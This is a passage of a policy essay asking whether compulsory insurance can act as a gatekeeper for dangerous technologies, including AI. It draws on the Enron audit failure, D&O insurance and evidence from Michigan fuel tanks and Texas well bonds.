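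Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002 and blamed him for the shredding. Duncan told investigators that during regular conference calls, executives in Chicago had discussed the need to follow the document policy, according to CNN/Money (2002). If his account was right, the head office was involved as well, and better control of local partners would not have been enough.

*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes the six-week trial that ended in June 2002 with a jury convicting Andersen of obstruction of justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies that summer.

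In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction over the destruction of Enron-related documents. The law made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" someone to destroy documents in order to keep them out of an official proceeding. *Significant Meaninglessness*, a Cato Institute article, explains that the trial judge had told the jury that an intent to "impede" official fact-finding was enough to make persuasion corrupt. The justices thought this would let a jury convict people who didn't know they were doing anything wrong. *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes their remark that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required".

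The reversal does little to show that Andersen was an effective gatekeeper. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late* stresses that the court did not decide whether the firm had behaved properly in every respect. The charge was also about destroying documents in the autumn of 2001, after the audits had already failed.

### Why a firm with so much to lose gave way

A gatekeeper fails when it vouches for a statement that it knows is false or misleading, or could have found to be with reasonable effort. This definition comes from a review of *Gatekeepers*, a 2006 book by the Columbia law professor John Coffee. In an article with the same main title, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented.

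Kraakman's answer was that this makes sense under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough to deter it.
- The gatekeeper does not have enough reason of its own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

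Penalties are clearly inadequate for a judgment-proof firm with a dangerous technology, which is why people want a gatekeeper. The condition that the gatekeeper be reliable is much harder to meet. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have refused its approval but didn't do so until the company was close to collapse.

Andersen's failure to refuse is puzzling because it had good commercial reasons to do so. An auditor's business depends on its reputation, since investors would ignore the signature of a firm known to sign anything. In 1990 an American appeals court reasoned that an accounting firm would hardly risk that reputation to keep two years' fees from one client. Andersen took in about $9 billion a year worldwide, so the $52 million from Enron was about 0.6 percent of its revenue. If all its work was equally profitable, risking the whole firm to keep Enron made sense only if the chance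 of ruin was below about 0.6 percent. Even with fees of $100 million, that threshold would be only about 1.1 percent.

*Understanding Enron* (Coffee, 2002) offered several explanations for why Andersen gave in. The simplest is that losing Enron would have mattered more to Duncan, the partner who ran the account, than to the firm. It would have cost the firm 0.6 percent of its income, but Enron was by far Duncan's most important client, and losing it might have ended his career. Even a firm worth far more than any one client can give in if it leaves the decision to someone whose career depends on that client.

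This explanation is incomplete. Duncan did not decide alone to keep Enron as a client in February 2001, and he could not have removed a member of the technical group without the firm's consent. Something must also have weakened the resolve of partners who did not depend on Enron.

Coffee thought that consulting was part of the reason auditors gave way. A company that sacked its auditor had to announce the change, and investors would want to know why. But it could quietly take its consulting work elsewhere, so outsiders couldn't see when a company was using that threat to put pressure on its auditor. By 2000, more than half of what Andersen earned from Enron came from work other than the audit.

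Auditors' legal risk had also fallen. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs could not use the main federal securities-fraud law to sue people who had only helped with someone else's fraud. In 1995 Congress made securities suits harder to bring and limited most defendants to paying their own share of the damages. An auditor that gave in to a client in the late 1990s therefore stood to gain more and lose less than it would have ten years earlier.

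The last explanation is the stock market boom. Investors whose shares keep rising do not look hard at who signed the accounts, so an auditor gets little credit for being strict. Meanwhile, Coffee argued in a speech reported by Knowledge at Wharton that executives whose pay depended on the share price were under pressure to inflate earnings. He told Multinational Monitor (2002) that some managers will always do this, so the real question was why the gatekeepers had not caught it despite what he called "plenty of warning".

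These explanations are hard to separate because consulting, weaker law and the boom all arrived in the same decade. Coffee also warned against reading too much into Enron, calling it a "maddeningly idiosyncratic" case that could not by itself show that the whole system had failed. But Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of the 2006 book, noted that hundreds of companies had to correct their published accounts around that time, and that the SEC sued in scores of cases. This record shows that auditors gave way fairly often, but nobody has a matching count of the times an auditor refused to sign and the client backed down, since those cases rarely become public.

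### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and many investors refuse to buy, or are barred from buying, bonds rated below investment grade. The borrower usually pays for the rating. The three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

The credit rating agencies had a reason to delay downgrading Enron that had little to do with fees. A lower rating would allow some of Enron's lenders to demand early repayment, so a downgrade was likely to bankrupt the company. Where insurance is mandatory, an insurer would be in much the same position, since withdrawing cover would shut the customer down. That power makes the insurer useful as a gatekeeper, but it also makes refusing cover a drastic step, which people tend to put off while there is still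 some hope of avoiding it.

A few years later the agencies made a far larger mistake. They gave their highest ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by risky American home loans, and many of these securities collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. The banks that put the securities together paid for the ratings. A handful of banks brought the agencies a steady stream of deals, and a bank that didn't like a rating could take its next deal to another agency. The agency would then lose much more than the fee for a single rating.

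*Intermediaries Revisited* contrasts this episode with the theory that a certifier with a reputation to protect will be almost infallible. It notes that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of laxity, collusion and self-dealing. The mortgage ratings are in one way better evidence for the objection than Enron is, because they cannot be blamed on one partner in Houston. But the rating agencies also relied on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default at once, so some of the bad ratings were probably honest mistakes about correlated losses. An insurer could make the same mistake about a new technology without any pressure from its customers.

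### The objection applied to insurers

Applied to the insurer of a dangerous technology, the objection can be put in six steps:

1. Under a mandate, a firm may develop the technology only if an insurer agrees to cover it.
2. Insurers earn their income from the firms they cover. If a technology has only a few developers, an insurer that turns one away loses a large part of that income.
3. A firm that dislikes an insurer's terms can go to a rival, or can take its other insurance business away.
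4. The employees who decide whether to cover a firm gain from keeping it this year, while a catastrophe would probably come after they have moved on, if it came at all.
5. Gatekeepers in this position often approve what they have reason to refuse, even if their employer has far more to lose than the client is worth.
6. So insurers will often cover projects that they have reason to think too dangerous.

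The claim about income applies more strongly to insurers of a new technology than it did to Andersen. Andersen had thousands of clients, yet it gave way to Enron, which brought in less than a hundredth of its revenue. A specialist insurer with six customers would lose about a sixth of its premiums by refusing one of them. A very large insurer could afford the loss more easily, but it might leave the decision to a small department that depended on those six customers for its income, which would put the department head in roughly the same position as Duncan.

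The threat to take business elsewhere depends more on how the state writes the mandate. A technology company also needs cover for its buildings, staff and directors, and it could threaten to move those policies to another insurer, much as Enron could threaten to move its consulting work. The state could prevent this by barring the insurer that provides a firm's compulsory cover from selling that firm anything else. Congress did something similar in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The single pool of insurers that Trout prefers would also leave a firm with no more lenient insurer to switch to.

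A pool would still depend on its customers for income, and its staff would still be tempted to put this year ahead of later ones. That temptation is worse for catastrophes than for accounting fraud, because Enron's false accounts were exposed within about four years, much sooner than an underpriced one-in-1,000 risk is likely to be.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that gatekeepers in this position often give way. Andersen and the rating agencies support that claim, but without a count of the cases where gatekeepers refused, it is hard to tell how often they give way. Applying the claim to insurers also means treating them like auditors, but there is a large difference between the two because an insurer has to pay for the loss.

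Even if the conclusion is true, a mandate might still be useful. A gatekeeper that gives in to some customers may still stop others, or get them to make changes that cost little. Whether the mandate does good on balance depends on how everyone else responds. Enron's directors asked fewer questions because Andersen had said it was comfortable. If officials, investors and neighbours came to treat an insurance policy as proof of safety, a weak insurer could leave them worse off than having no insurer.

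### Punishment after the event

A defender of private gatekeepers can answer that Andersen's fate supports their case. Andersen was destroyed after it gave way, whereas a careless government department usually survives. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which supported Andersen's appeal, described the firm in *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* as "essentially driven out of business". Every other auditor saw this happen, and an insurer tempted to overlook a danger would presumably remember it.

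The government's prosecution also helped destroy Andersen. Clients had started to leave before the indictment in March 2002, but many more left afterwards, and the conviction barred the firm from auditing public companies. The prosecution may have mattered more than the lost reputation, in which case Andersen's collapse is evidence for strict public enforcement rather than for market discipline. The punishment was also clumsy, because the firm could not be revived when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

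The main objection is that such punishment comes too late. Arthur Andersen's closure did not restore the money that Enron's shareholders had lost, or its employees' retirement savings. People can at least rebuild some of their savings. If a similar failure by an insurer led to the release of one of the designed viruses that Joy worried about, closing the insurer the following year would not help anyone who had caught it.

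This is right about the victims of the first disaster, but the threat of punishment afterwards can still deter gatekeepers if they expect it to be carried out. Past cases suggest that they often do not. In June 2001 Andersen agreed to pay $7 million to settle the SEC's charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management, and four months later Duncan's team was shredding Enron's papers. The rating agencies kept their business after Enron and then misjudged mortgage securities on a much larger scale.

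The agencies survived partly because investors and borrowers had hardly anyone else to go to. The loss of Andersen left only four big accounting firms, which made it harder to punish the next offender. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the four, over illegal tax shelters, but they settled instead of putting the firm on trial. A pool of insurers would be hard to punish for the same reason. Customers could not leave a careless pool, and the state could not close it without closing the whole industry it insured. The remaining threat would be the claims the pool had to pay, but Enron's own liability insurers faced that threat too and still covered the company.

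## Whether insurers, who pay for losses, are stricter than auditors

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, could lose its reputation, but that depended on whom other people blamed after the collapse. An insurer has to pay claims whether or not anyone blames it. For example, an insurer that charges $1 million a year for $50 million of cover pays out the equivalent of fifty years' premiums if the customer fails and the claims use up the policy.

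*Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022) gives a strong version of this reply to the Enron objection. Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, points out that people often forgive a gatekeeper for missing a danger because they can't tell whether a more careful one would have caught it. Investors can sue auditors and lawyers, but there is no realistic chance that they will pay everything the victims recover. Insurers also see disputes that other gatekeepers may never hear of, such as the 7.7 percent of securities cases that settle before anyone files a complaint.

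The table compares an outside insurer with an auditor, a rating agency and a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures.

| Gatekeeper | Who pays it | What it loses if the client fails | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The company it audits | The client, some reputation, perhaps damages | After someone exposes the false accounts |
| Rating agency | Usually the borrower it rates | Some reputation | After the default |
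| Outside insurer | The firm it covers | The claims, up to the policy limit or its own capital | When it settles or a court rules, perhaps years later |
| Captive | The firm that owns it | Its capital, which came from that firm | At the same time as an outside insurer |

The reply works only if the insurer is a separate company. A firm that buys cover from a captive, an insurer it owns, is still risking its own money and doesn't have to persuade any outsider that the project is safe. Trout would therefore not let AI developers use pure captives to meet any insurance mandate.

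If bearing losses makes insurers strict, those who pay for misconduct by company managers ought to watch the managers closely.

### Insurance for company directors

Nearly all American public companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. It pays when shareholders sue the people who run the company, and it usually covers the company as well.

Directors rarely have to pay anything themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched court records and the press back to 1980 and questioned lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers, brokers and officials. They found thirteen cases in which outside directors, who do not manage the company, paid with their own money. Shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. For the threat of a lawsuit to make managers more careful, most of the financial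 pressure has to come through the insurer.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance is a favourable test for insurers in one respect: claims are common enough that an insurer with several hundred customers would soon find out if it had misjudged them. Baker and Griffith estimated in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007) that a public company had about a 2 percent chance each year of facing a shareholder class action. The average settlement between 2002 and 2005 was $22.3 million.

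Baker and Griffith, both law professors, interviewed 41 people in the business between late 2004 and early 2006. Twenty-one were underwriters from fourteen insurers, and the rest were actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and managers who buy insurance for companies. The sample was not random, and people may flatter their own trade, so the researchers talked to both buyers and sellers. A small study could cover much of the market because two insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half the premiums for primary cover, the layer that pays first.

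The underwriters tried to charge riskier companies more. They asked detailed questions about how a company was run, and cared more about its culture and the character of its managers than about the formal structures that academics usually measure. This is roughly what supporters of insurance would hope for.

In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, a second article on this research, Baker and Griffith (2007) reported that insurers neither monitored companies after selling them a policy nor controlled the cost of defending lawsuits. According to Verstein, the research found only one hint of an insurer demanding that a company change its behaviour because of concerns about how it was run. Insurers can ask a new customer whether it knows of anything likely to lead to a claim, but they only sometimes ask again at renewal.

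Verstein cites figures from the insurance broker Aon showing yearly renewal rates of 93 to 96 percent from 2012 to 2018. A high renewal rate alone proves little, since a well-run company and its insurer may have no reason to part. But he also found that premiums mostly rose together across the market, except after a costly lawsuit. This suggests that insurers paid little attention to whether a particular customer was getting worse.

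It is less clear how much prices reflect risk. According to *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on a later book by Baker and Griffith, they found that premiums do not actually vary with risk, though their 2007 article said that underwriters try to make them vary. Verstein's account fits both findings reasonably well, because he thinks insurers price new customers partly by risk and then adjust the price with the market. He thinks even the initial differences are probably too small to change how anyone runs a company. For large companies, the average premium was far less than 1 percent of the company's value.

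### The cover Enron carried

Enron had bought about $350 million of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. Treasury & Risk's *Covered?* (2002) reported that two of Enron's insurers, Royal and St. Paul, moved to rescind $50 million of it after the company collapsed. They argued that Enron had misled them by submitting accounts that it later had to correct. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had approved those accounts, so the insurers had relied on a check that failed. Verstein quotes Joseph Grundfest, who asked in 2002 why D&O insurers did not insist on approving the auditors of the companies they covered. Such a condition would have prevented Enron from keeping an auditor its insurers distrusted, but they might well have approved Andersen.

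The other insurers did pay. In early 2005, a judge gave preliminary approval to a $168 million settlement between shareholders and eighteen former Enron directors. Insurance Journal's *News from Worldcom, Enron and Spitzer Invades PLUS Symposium* (2005) reported that insurance would cover $155 million and ten directors would pay the remaining $13 million.

The Enron case is weaker evidence against insurers than against auditors. Andersen's partners discussed their doubts about Enron and kept it as a client anyway, whereas the insurers may have been fooled. But supporters of insurance as a check expect insurers to avoid being fooled because they have money at stake, and Enron's insurers had a lot at stake.

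Cancelling a policy after the fact can also lead later customers to protect their cover by telling the insurer less. In Treasury & Risk, Mark Miller, a lawyer who represented directors against their insurers, advised companies not to attach financial statements to an application, because the insurer would say it had been duped if the statements turned out to be wrong.

Insurers also raised their prices, and some doubled or tripled them. Raising prices for everyone brings in money for claims, but it gives an honest company no advantage over a dishonest one. More usefully, some insurers changed their contracts to require directors and officers to pay a percentage of the legal fees.

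### Why paying for losses did not make them strict

The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006) reported that thoughtful outsiders kept asking why directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers don't attach conditions to their policies, as banks do with loans and property insurers do with buildings cover.

Baker and Griffith thought that information was a large part of the answer. Advice on preventing fires applies to most buildings, but advice on preventing lawsuits may apply only to the company it was developed for. An insurer would have to pay a lot to develop that advice and could not reuse it elsewhere.

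Verstein doubts this, because an insurer that can judge a new applicant could use the same methods on an existing customer. Other insurers monitor very specific risks. When Miramax wanted to insure the film *Cold Mountain* against problems with Nicole Kidman's knee, she had to wear a support bandage and the producers had to use a double for anything that might strain the knee. Insurers of police departments write guidebooks, design training and drop departments that seem unwilling to improve.

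A better explanation may be that the people who choose a D&O insurer do not want a strict one. Shareholders would benefit if someone monitored the managers, but managers approve the purchase and would have to accept the monitoring. In 2003, one insurer tried to offer better terms to companies that agreed to a review, but clients and brokers were extremely reluctant. In *The Missing Monitor*, Baker and Griffith concluded that this conflict of interest explained at least part of the lack of monitoring.

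Verstein adds that the insurer may not mind either, because it can recover its money by raising the company's premiums. If a lawsuit costs the insurer $20 million, charging the company an extra $4 million a year for five years recovers the whole loss, ignoring interest. Verstein calls this passive insurance. The insurer acts more like a lender than a gatekeeper, and it has little reason to prevent the next lawsuit as long as the company remains a customer. An active insurer would estimate the danger beforehand, charge for it and press the company to reduce it.

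Insurers also give way to customers when a case settles. Stanford Law School's *Outside Directors' Liability* says they rarely reject a settlement that the plaintiffs and directors have accepted, partly because of legal rules and partly from "a fear of alienating future customers". It reports no known case since 1990 of an insurer forcing a defendant in a shareholder suit to go to trial. This is the closest parallel to Andersen in the D&O evidence, because the insurers seem to give up some of their own money to stay on good terms with policy buyers.

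A D&O insurer can recover a loss from the client's future premiums. An insurer that has just paid $50 billion for the release of a designed virus cannot expect to, because the laboratory will almost certainly be bankrupt. It therefore has a better reason than a D&O insurer to look for problems before a loss. But the conflict of interest remains, because the laboratory still chooses its insurer, and a chief executive who dislikes inspectors can pick the one that sends the fewest.

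There is some recent evidence that insurers become stricter when they cannot treat losses as routine. Miazad (2024) interviewed industry experts and found that D&O insurers were beginning to monitor how companies dealt with climate change. Miazad argues that they did so because climate risk, unlike ordinary bad management, threatens the insurance industry's own finances. The practice was only starting, so it is too early to tell whether it will change how companies behave.

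### Reducing claims without reducing harm

An insurer also pays for the harm its client is legally liable for, which can be less than the harm the client causes. Suppose a firm has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, and victims could prove their case half the time. The expected harm is $100 million a year and the expected claims are $50 million. A safety programme that halved the chance of an accident would save the insurer $25 million a year. Legal advice that halved the victims' chance of proving their case would save the same amount and probably cost much less. But only the safety programme would reduce the expected harm, by $50 million a year, and the legal advice would leave more victims uncompensated.

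Critics of insurance have documented this failure and others. Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, summarises a 2022 critique by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. In some cases, insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. In others, they failed to control moral hazard, failed to work together, or charged too little to win market share.

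Competing insurers may spend too little on prevention. Suppose a $10 million study would reveal how to prevent $30 million of claims across an industry. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $6 million, so it would not pay for the study, even though the industry would gain $20 million overall. If the insurer raised its premiums to recover the cost, its rivals could read the results and undercut it.

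Secrecy makes the problem worse, as cyber insurance shows. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, has written with Schwarcz about its lessons for insuring AI. Wolff (2026) compared it with car insurance in a podcast interview, *Managing AI Risks*. Car crashes are common and drivers almost always report them to an insurer, so insurers could learn which precautions worked and promote seat belts and airbags. Companies often keep data breaches quiet because they fear the news will hurt their business, which makes it harder for insurers to learn which precautions work.

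An insurer that helps a customer keep the cause of an accident secret may save money on that claim, but other firms and their insurers lose a chance to learn how to prevent the next accident. A mandate could counter this by requiring firms to report accidents and near misses, and Wolff favours reporting requirements for AI.

### The insurer that cannot pay

An underpriced policy can go decades without a claim even if the yearly chance of disaster is well above 1 in 1,000. Suppose an insurer provides $50 billion of cover against a disaster that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. The expected claims are $250 million a year, but the insurer charges only half that. There is about a 90 percent chance (0.995 to the 20th power) that twenty years pass without a disaster, in which case the insurer will have collected $2.5 billion in premiums and paid no claims. It would take about 138 years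 for the chance of at least one disaster to reach 50 percent.

An insurer may undercharge even if it knows the true risk. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital and no reinsurance covers a firm against a $50 billion disaster that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. If the disaster happens, the insurer's shareholders lose the $5 billion, and the firm and its victims bear the other $45 billion. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore only $25 million a year. Ignoring running costs, they make money on average at any premium much above that, although the full cover should cost $250 million a year.

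The mandate was meant to solve the problem of judgment-proof firms, but in this case the insurer is judgment-proof too, so it also has too little reason to pay for inspections. If inspections costing $20 million a year would halve the risk, they would prevent $125 million of expected losses but save the insurer's shareholders only $12.5 million. A purely self-interested insurer would not pay for them unless it had at least $8 billion of its own money at stake.

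Solvency rules should prevent this, but Europe's standard is poorly suited to this policy. It requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5 percent of years, and a 1-in-200 disaster does not happen in 99.5 percent of years. Read literally, the standard could allow an insurer that had sold only this policy to hold almost no capital. A sensible supervisor would presumably notice and demand more.

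The 2008 financial crisis showed that companies whose whole business is risk can promise more than they can pay. AIG, one of the two leading D&O insurers, had sold large amounts of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. PropertyCasualty360's *Size of D&O Settlements Exploding* (2014) lists a $960 million settlement of claims that AIG had misled investors about its financial condition, including its swaps and securities lending. The swaps came from a financial products unit, not AIG's regulated insurance companies, so they are weak evidence of how its liability underwriters treated customers.

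The bond insurers are a closer parallel, because they were regulated insurance companies. They had promised to pay investors if mortgage securities defaulted, and the crisis crippled several of them. They badly underestimated how many borrowers could default at once, even though their own capital was at stake. The rating agencies, which mostly risked their reputations, made the same mistake. This is fairly strong evidence that having to pay for losses does not keep an insurer from misjudging a rare, correlated risk, but it is not evidence that the bond insurers knew better and gave in to their customers.

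### Who should choose the insurer

Verstein would address passive D&O insurance by forbidding an insurer to cover the same company for more than five years. An insurer that could not count on recovering its losses later would have to estimate the risk now and charge for it. The limit would break up most existing relationships, because 95 percent of customers renew each year, which means about 77 percent stay for at least five years. American law already makes audit partners rotate every five years, on the theory that a partner who will soon lose a client has less reason to please it.

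Rotation would probably help less with a dangerous technology. An insurer that must leave after five years has little reason to pay for safety research that will mostly benefit its successor. If only a few insurers sell the cover, each can also expect the firm to come back, and may not want a reputation for being difficult, since the firm would still choose its next insurer.

Publicity might put some pressure on that choice. Griffith argued in *Uncovering a gatekeeper* that the SEC should make companies disclose the details of their D&O policies, because in a well-working market the premium would show investors what the insurer thought of the company. Canada already requires some of this disclosure. If a laboratory handling dangerous viruses had to publish its premium and the premium suddenly tripled, neighbours and officials would have a reason to ask questions. A low premium would tell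 them much less, since the insurer might just be competing for business or be unable to pay claims.

A mandate could also stop firms from choosing their own inspectors. A public body could assign inspectors, pay them from a levy on insured firms, and send their reports to every insurer that might offer cover. Insurers would still set premiums and pay claims, but none could win a customer by promising a gentler inspection. But the inspectors would have no money at stake, so someone would have to check a sample of their work.

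## Whether compulsory insurance has made dangerous industries safer

Governments have required several dangerous industries to carry insurance, and economists have measured how accidents changed in a few of them. The best evidence comes from gas stations in Michigan.

### Underground fuel tanks

Gas stations keep their fuel in underground tanks. Before 1990 nearly all of these tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. A slow leak left alone can spread into the groundwater and force a town to close its wells. Many stations are small businesses, and a large leak can easily cost more to clean up than the station will ever earn, so the owners are often judgment-proof.

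In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required fuel tank owners to carry at least $1 million of cover for each leak. They could buy it from a private insurer or join a state fund where one existed. Many states set up funds after station owners complained that private cover was scarce and expensive. A typical fund charged $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and got most of its money from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon.

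By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks from 1990 to 2003 in the two states and in Indiana, whose fund had stayed solvent, using records that covered about 236,000 tanks.

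| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect their old tanks against rust. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Michigan had about 26,000 facilities, so it had roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years, than if its rate had fallen only as much as Illinois's. At an average of $125,000 a leak, the state avoided about $400 million in cleanup costs.

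The most likely reason is that private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 to cover a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which cost about $2,700 under the study's assumptions about loans and interest rates. An owner in the Illinois fund would have paid the same $2,700 and saved nothing on premiums.

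About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the study, and the other half came from stations that closed. Michigan's stations were no more likely to close than Illinois's, but the ones that closed had leaked more. This is close to Joy's prediction that insurance would push the most dangerous things out of the market.

The private insurers were also stricter than the public funds. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that state funds did not always use their power to refuse payment to owners who had broken the rules. Owners and state legislators had come to think of the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have delayed a cleanup that everyone wanted. Commercial insurers often refused to cover tanks that fell short of the EPA's new standards, years before the law required old tanks to meet them.

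These insurers had a much easier job than the insurer of a dangerous laboratory would have. At Michigan's early rate, an insurer with 1,000 stations would have received about 65 claims in its first year, and would have found out almost at once if its prices were too low. These insurers also had too many customers to worry about losing one.

The study is limited because only one state changed its system, and that state started with the most leaks and so had the most room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have dropped to about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. On that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks in eight years rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect.

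Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak. Zurich raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent after an owner reported one, while the state funds kept charging the same fee. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because an owner who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of the insurance, and anyone who later wanted to buy the station would test the soil. The researchers admit they have no hard data on hidden leaks. They also lacked installation dates for more than half of the tanks in Illinois and Indiana, so their figures on which stations were open are less reliable than their counts of leaks. Nine other states later closed their funds, and the researchers hoped someone would repeat the study there.

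The result is good evidence that private insurance priced by risk prevents more accidents than public insurance sold at a flat fee. But because owners in all three states had to have cover, it also cannot show that either kind is better than no insurance. Only theory supports that claim. For example, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work on tank owners even where fines fail because small firms escape them through bankruptcy.

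### Oil and gas wells

Texas comes closer to a test of a mandate. When an oil well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep oil, gas and salty water from leaking into the ground. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an orphan and the state has to plug it. Many operators are tiny. In the late 1990s, two-fifths of those in Texas took in less than about $86,000 a year.

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every operator to post a bond. A bond is a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay the state a fixed amount if the operator does not clean up. The surety looks at the operator's finances and safety record before setting a price, and may refuse to issue the bond. In these respects a bond is much like liability insurance, but a surety that has to pay can demand the money back from the operator.

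Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could measure some of the law's effects unusually well because firms became subject to it at different times. Operators must renew their licences every year with the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas. The new rule applied to each firm from its first renewal after the start of March 2002, and the commission had assigned the renewal months. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet.

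According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of operators went out of business in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7 percent did so in each year. The smaller firms produced about 5 percent less once they needed a bond, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

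Damage also fell. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Operators broke environmental rules about 23 percent less often. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, shows that small drillers accounted for the fall in violations of water-protection rules, while large drillers hardly changed. Some small drillers became more careful, and those with the worst records tended to leave.

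The evidence about which firms left is stronger than the evidence about pollution. Boomhower's main pollution figures compare the years before and after the rule, so other changes at the same time could have affected them. A rise in oil prices, for instance, would make operators less inclined to abandon their wells, though it would not easily explain why orphan wells fell so suddenly or why large firms' violations stayed about the same.

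The bonds had a surprisingly large effect given how small they were. Texas law sets the amounts, and John McFarland, a lawyer who writes about oil and gas, noted during a later review of the Railroad Commission that nobody had revised them since 1991. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that an operator who bonds wells one at a time must provide $2 per foot of depth, while plugging cost an average of about $16 per foot in 2024. At those rates, an operator who abandoned a worthless 5,000-foot well would lose a $10,000 bond but avoid about $80,000 in plugging costs, saving about $70,000.

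A $10,000 bond gives an operator little reason to plug a well. Texas's rule probably worked mostly by keeping out firms that no surety would back at a price they could afford, since even for that amount a surety does not want a customer who is likely to disappear. But the paperwork and checks can also make a bond too expensive for a small firm that would have done no harm. Boomhower thinks some of the production Texas lost may have been doing more harm than it was worth, but he does not claim that all of it was.

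It is less clear how long the benefits lasted. TIPRO's *Financial Assurances* (2023), a booklet from an association of Texas producers, counts 9,372 orphan wells in April 2016, 8,599 fewer than in 2002, a fall of almost half. But the number also falls when the state plugs wells at public expense, and the association has an interest in showing that bonds are already high enough. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (2026) reports that the cost of dealing with the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026, and attributes this to higher costs as well as to more and deeper orphan wells. If a law fixes the amount of cover in dollars and the cost of an accident keeps rising, the required insurance covers a smaller and smaller share of that cost.

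### Car insurance

Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that more people died on the roads when American states made car insurance compulsory. They attributed the increase to moral hazard, meaning that drivers took less care once they were insured.

Many of the drivers who had gone without insurance were presumably short of money, like the owners of small gas stations, but they still had reason to drive carefully because most crashes do limited damage. A driver with $20,000 in savings could lose a good part of it by denting someone's car, and insurance takes that worry away. The owner of a station with a badly leaking tank may face a bill for several times what he owns, so he has little reason to be careful even without insurance.

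The effect of compulsory insurance on safety also depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can find out a fuel tank's age and material, which predict leaks fairly well. A traditional car insurer knows a driver's age, address and past claims, but not whether he looks at his phone while driving. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers became safer when their insurer monitored how they drove. These drivers had volunteered for monitoring, and people who drive badly on purpose might not, but the result suggests that car insurance failed to make driving safer partly because insurers could not see how people drove.

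Enforcement may also explain some of the difference. Regulators believed that nearly every tank owner had the required cover, and a gas station can't easily operate unnoticed. A driver whom every insurer turns down can still drive, so car insurers are less able to keep the worst drivers off the road. Texas also avoided much of the moral hazard, because an operator with a bond must repay the surety for any claims the surety pays.

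These comparisons do not prove which difference mattered most. The car study compared compulsory cover with a system in which many people had none, while the tank study compared two kinds of compulsory cover. Still, all three cases fit Shavell's theory that insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are.

None of this evidence is about catastrophes. A leaking tank costs $125,000 on average, and an insurer can learn how to insure tanks from thousands of leaks. Nuclear power, which has had compulsory insurance for decades, is the closest case to the technologies that worried Joy.

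### How nuclear insurance works

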